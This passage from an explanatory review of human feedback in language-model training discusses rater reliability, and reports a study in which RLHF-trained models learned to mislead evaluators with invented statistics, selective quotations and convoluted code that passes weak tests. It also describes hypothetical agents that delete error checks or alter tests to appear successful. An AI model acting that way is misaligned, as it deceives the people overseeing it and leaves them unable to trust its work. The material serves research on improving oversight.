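Asking raters the same question twice doesn't reveal a shared misunderstanding either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both can be consistent. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from a dataset about harmful requests, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. Consistency checks therefore affect what a model learns, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily right.

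An outside expert can provide a better check on crowd labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of all the items and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Agreement within the crowd was a useful sign that a label was correct, but not a guarantee, and the expert may have been wrong on some contested items.

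Screening raters doesn't necessarily raise agreement between them. InstructGPT's screened raters agreed 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group that OpenAI hired without a screening test. The two groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty, so the gap doesn't show that screening made raters worse, and agreement would have been a poor way to choose between the groups.

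### What the ratings measure

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly a survey, because it collects and combines people's judgements, and partly content moderation, because it determines what a model may say. They find that current practice falls short of survey research standards in defining what a question measures and whose opinions the answers represent. They also criticise how developers combine and interpret the answers.

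InstructGPT's raters received different instructions for training and evaluation. They were told to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater following these instructions could therefore prefer a bold medical answer in training and a cautious one in the evaluation. The raters were also an unusual group. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

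How a developer should check raters depends on their role. Coyne (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who provide independent evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority to decide because they represent the public. A test against the designers' answers suits raters who extend the designers' judgement. Raters who provide evidence need to be checked against the facts. Testing raters who represent the public against the designers' answers makes less sense, because it removes those who disagree with the company.

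Even detailed guidelines leave raters room for judgement. InstructGPT's evaluators could favour a less truthful or less harmless answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly worse in those other respects, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine. They still had to decide what counted as "much" and "slightly".

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure this freedom in two existing datasets. They took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had GPT-4o decide which of two answers each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other, raters still chose the other answer in 28.9% of pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

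Buyl and colleagues go too far in calling these choices arbitrary. The raters had never seen this list of principles, and Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about what was harmful. A "consensus" could also consist of one principle with a preference and 20 without any. GPT-4o may have applied the principles wrongly, as the researchers acknowledge. The figures measure how often raters departed from GPT-4o's application of the list, and some of those departures may have been good judgement.

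The reward models learned the departures, whatever their cause. Two reward models that the researchers trained on Anthropic's data went against the consensus in 22% and 23% of cases. If a guideline doesn't settle a conflict, the raters settle it themselves, and the model learns their unwritten solution.

### When training makes wrong answers convincing

A language model trained on raters' approval can learn to exploit the mistakes they share. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate the work of two small language models before and after such training. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming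 experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it.

The researchers trained the question-answering model using either a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments or one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

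| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more correct. With the reward model trained on judgements of arguments, evaluators did worse than chance. They made an effort, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs, and they were paid more for correct judgements.

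The models had become better at making wrong answers look right. The question-answering model invented statistics, picked out real quotations that seemed to support its mistakes, and made arguments that no longer contradicted themselves partway through. The programming model wrote tangled code that people could judge only by testing, and its wrong programs passed all three to five tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%, but evaluators found the fault in the original model's program, which was easier to read.

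When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. The time limits were also tight, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often an evaluator with plenty of time would be fooled.

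The evaluators had practised on warm-up examples, and the researchers had checked their skills, but they still missed errors. Programmers knew to look for common slips, such as reading past the end of a list, but the trained model made fewer of those. Practice items drawn from an old model can teach raters to look for mistakes that the new one no longer makes. Developers would have to keep replacing these items with errors from the current model, and someone would have to find those errors first.

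### Helping raters see more

Better displays could help raters notice what they now miss. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a screen that breaks two answers into short claims. For example, "The museum is free, opens at nine and closes on Mondays" would become three claims. Claims that seem less relevant to the question appear in paler grey, and lines connect similar claims in the two answers. Raters can still read the full text.

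In an online study, 160 people each made five comparisons with the DxHF screen and five with an ordinary one. Their choices matched those in an existing preference dataset 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = 0.029). Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF. When the researchers left out answers that people were completely sure of, the gap grew to 6.4 points (p = 0.006). But the screen may have affected people's confidence, so the remaining comparisons may not have been equally hard for the two screens.

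DxHF's gain of 4.7 points means about one more choice matching the dataset in every 21 comparisons. Six extra minutes is fairly little time for that improvement. If three people used the ordinary screen and made independent errors, their majority choice would match the dataset 67% of the time, hardly better than one person using DxHF. However, Shi and colleagues used only ten pairs of answers, removed questions that needed specialist knowledge, and measured accuracy as agreement with earlier raters.

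The display could introduce its own errors. It doesn't check whether a claim is true, so an invented statistic would look as credible as a real one. A false claim might appear in pale grey because it is only loosely related to the question. Splitting an argument into separate claims can also hide a bad inference between them. Shi and colleagues say the display is poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style, and some participants found it distracting for simple comparisons.

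Another language model could write a critique that points the rater to a possible mistake. Checking one suspicious sentence is easier than searching a whole answer, but the critic can be wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and the critic finds a fault in 80% of the wrong answers but also reports a false one in 20% of the correct answers. A rater who believes every critique will accept 4 wrong answers and reject 16 correct ones. That makes 20 mistakes, the same as approving everything, so the critiques help only if the rater can tell the real faults from the false ones.

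Researchers need to test these aids on mistakes that look right, because an aid may do well on obvious mistakes that raters would have caught anyway. Wen and colleagues note that Saunders and colleagues (2022) tested critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but that most work on helping evaluators had not.

Showing sources or reasoning has a similar weakness if the model chooses what to show. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage and read the model's argument, but a genuine quotation could mislead them because its context was elsewhere in the passage. A search that the rater controls is more independent of the model. Wang and colleagues encouraged raters to check claims on the internet but barred them from using language models. This ban rules out any help a critic model could provide, but it keeps another model's preferences out of data that is supposed to come from people.

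### What carries over from games and robots

Language-model raters routinely practise on examples with reference answers, as Sun and colleagues' participants practised rewarding a robot. That experiment had a control group, but a pass mark alone doesn't show whether training helped, because people who pass might have done just as well without it. To test this, a developer could give worked examples to a random half of its new recruits, then have experts with no time limit check both groups' ratings.

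InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and nine answers yield 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned details of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Kompatscher and colleagues also had trouble using every pair from their groups of robot clips, and sampled fewer of them.

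DxHF supports the broader finding that what people see affects the feedback they give. The evidence that people can learn to follow a preference model still comes from experiments with delivery vans and a space game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that the choice of preference model hardly matters for most feedback on language models, which concerns single answers. The two answers being compared respond to the same prompt, so the best possible answer is the same for both, and whichever earns more reward also has less regret. The researchers expect their methods to be more useful when language models carry out longer tasks.

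### Judging hours of work

The preference models can predict different choices when a software agent works for hours. Suppose one agent makes an error message disappear by deleting the check that produced it. Another spends the same time writing a test that reproduces the error, and the program still fails. A rater who judges what each agent has achieved so far may prefer the first, while one who judges the agents' decisions should prefer the second. The question on the screen has to make clear which judgement the developer wants, as it did in the van experiments.

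Raters also need to know what the agent could do next. The failing test is more valuable if the agent can use it to find the fault than if the agent will get stuck. A rater who last saw an older version of the agent may misjudge this.

If the rater compares two finished projects instead, these forecasts matter less, but a single preference between two runs of 400 steps doesn't show which steps made the difference. Rating every step would give the algorithm more to learn from, but few people could do it carefully, and many steps make sense only after seeing what came later.

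A rater who checks a random sample of steps will probably miss a rare mistake. If one of an agent's 400 steps deletes a user's file, a rater who opens 20 at random has a 5% chance of seeing it. The interface could instead pick out certain kinds of action, such as deleting files, changing tests or sending data elsewhere. A selection based only on the agent's own estimates, like the HIGHLIGHTS clips, could miss mistakes the agent doesn't recognise, and so could a summary written by the agent. A rater who reads only the summary is in much the same position as Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who had a persuasive argument and too little time to check it.

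Automatic tests can do some of the checking, leaving the rater to judge how the agent did the work and whether it did what the user wanted. Given Wen and colleagues' results with simple tests, the automatic tests should also cover unusual cases. The rater also needs to see whether the agent changed any of the tests.
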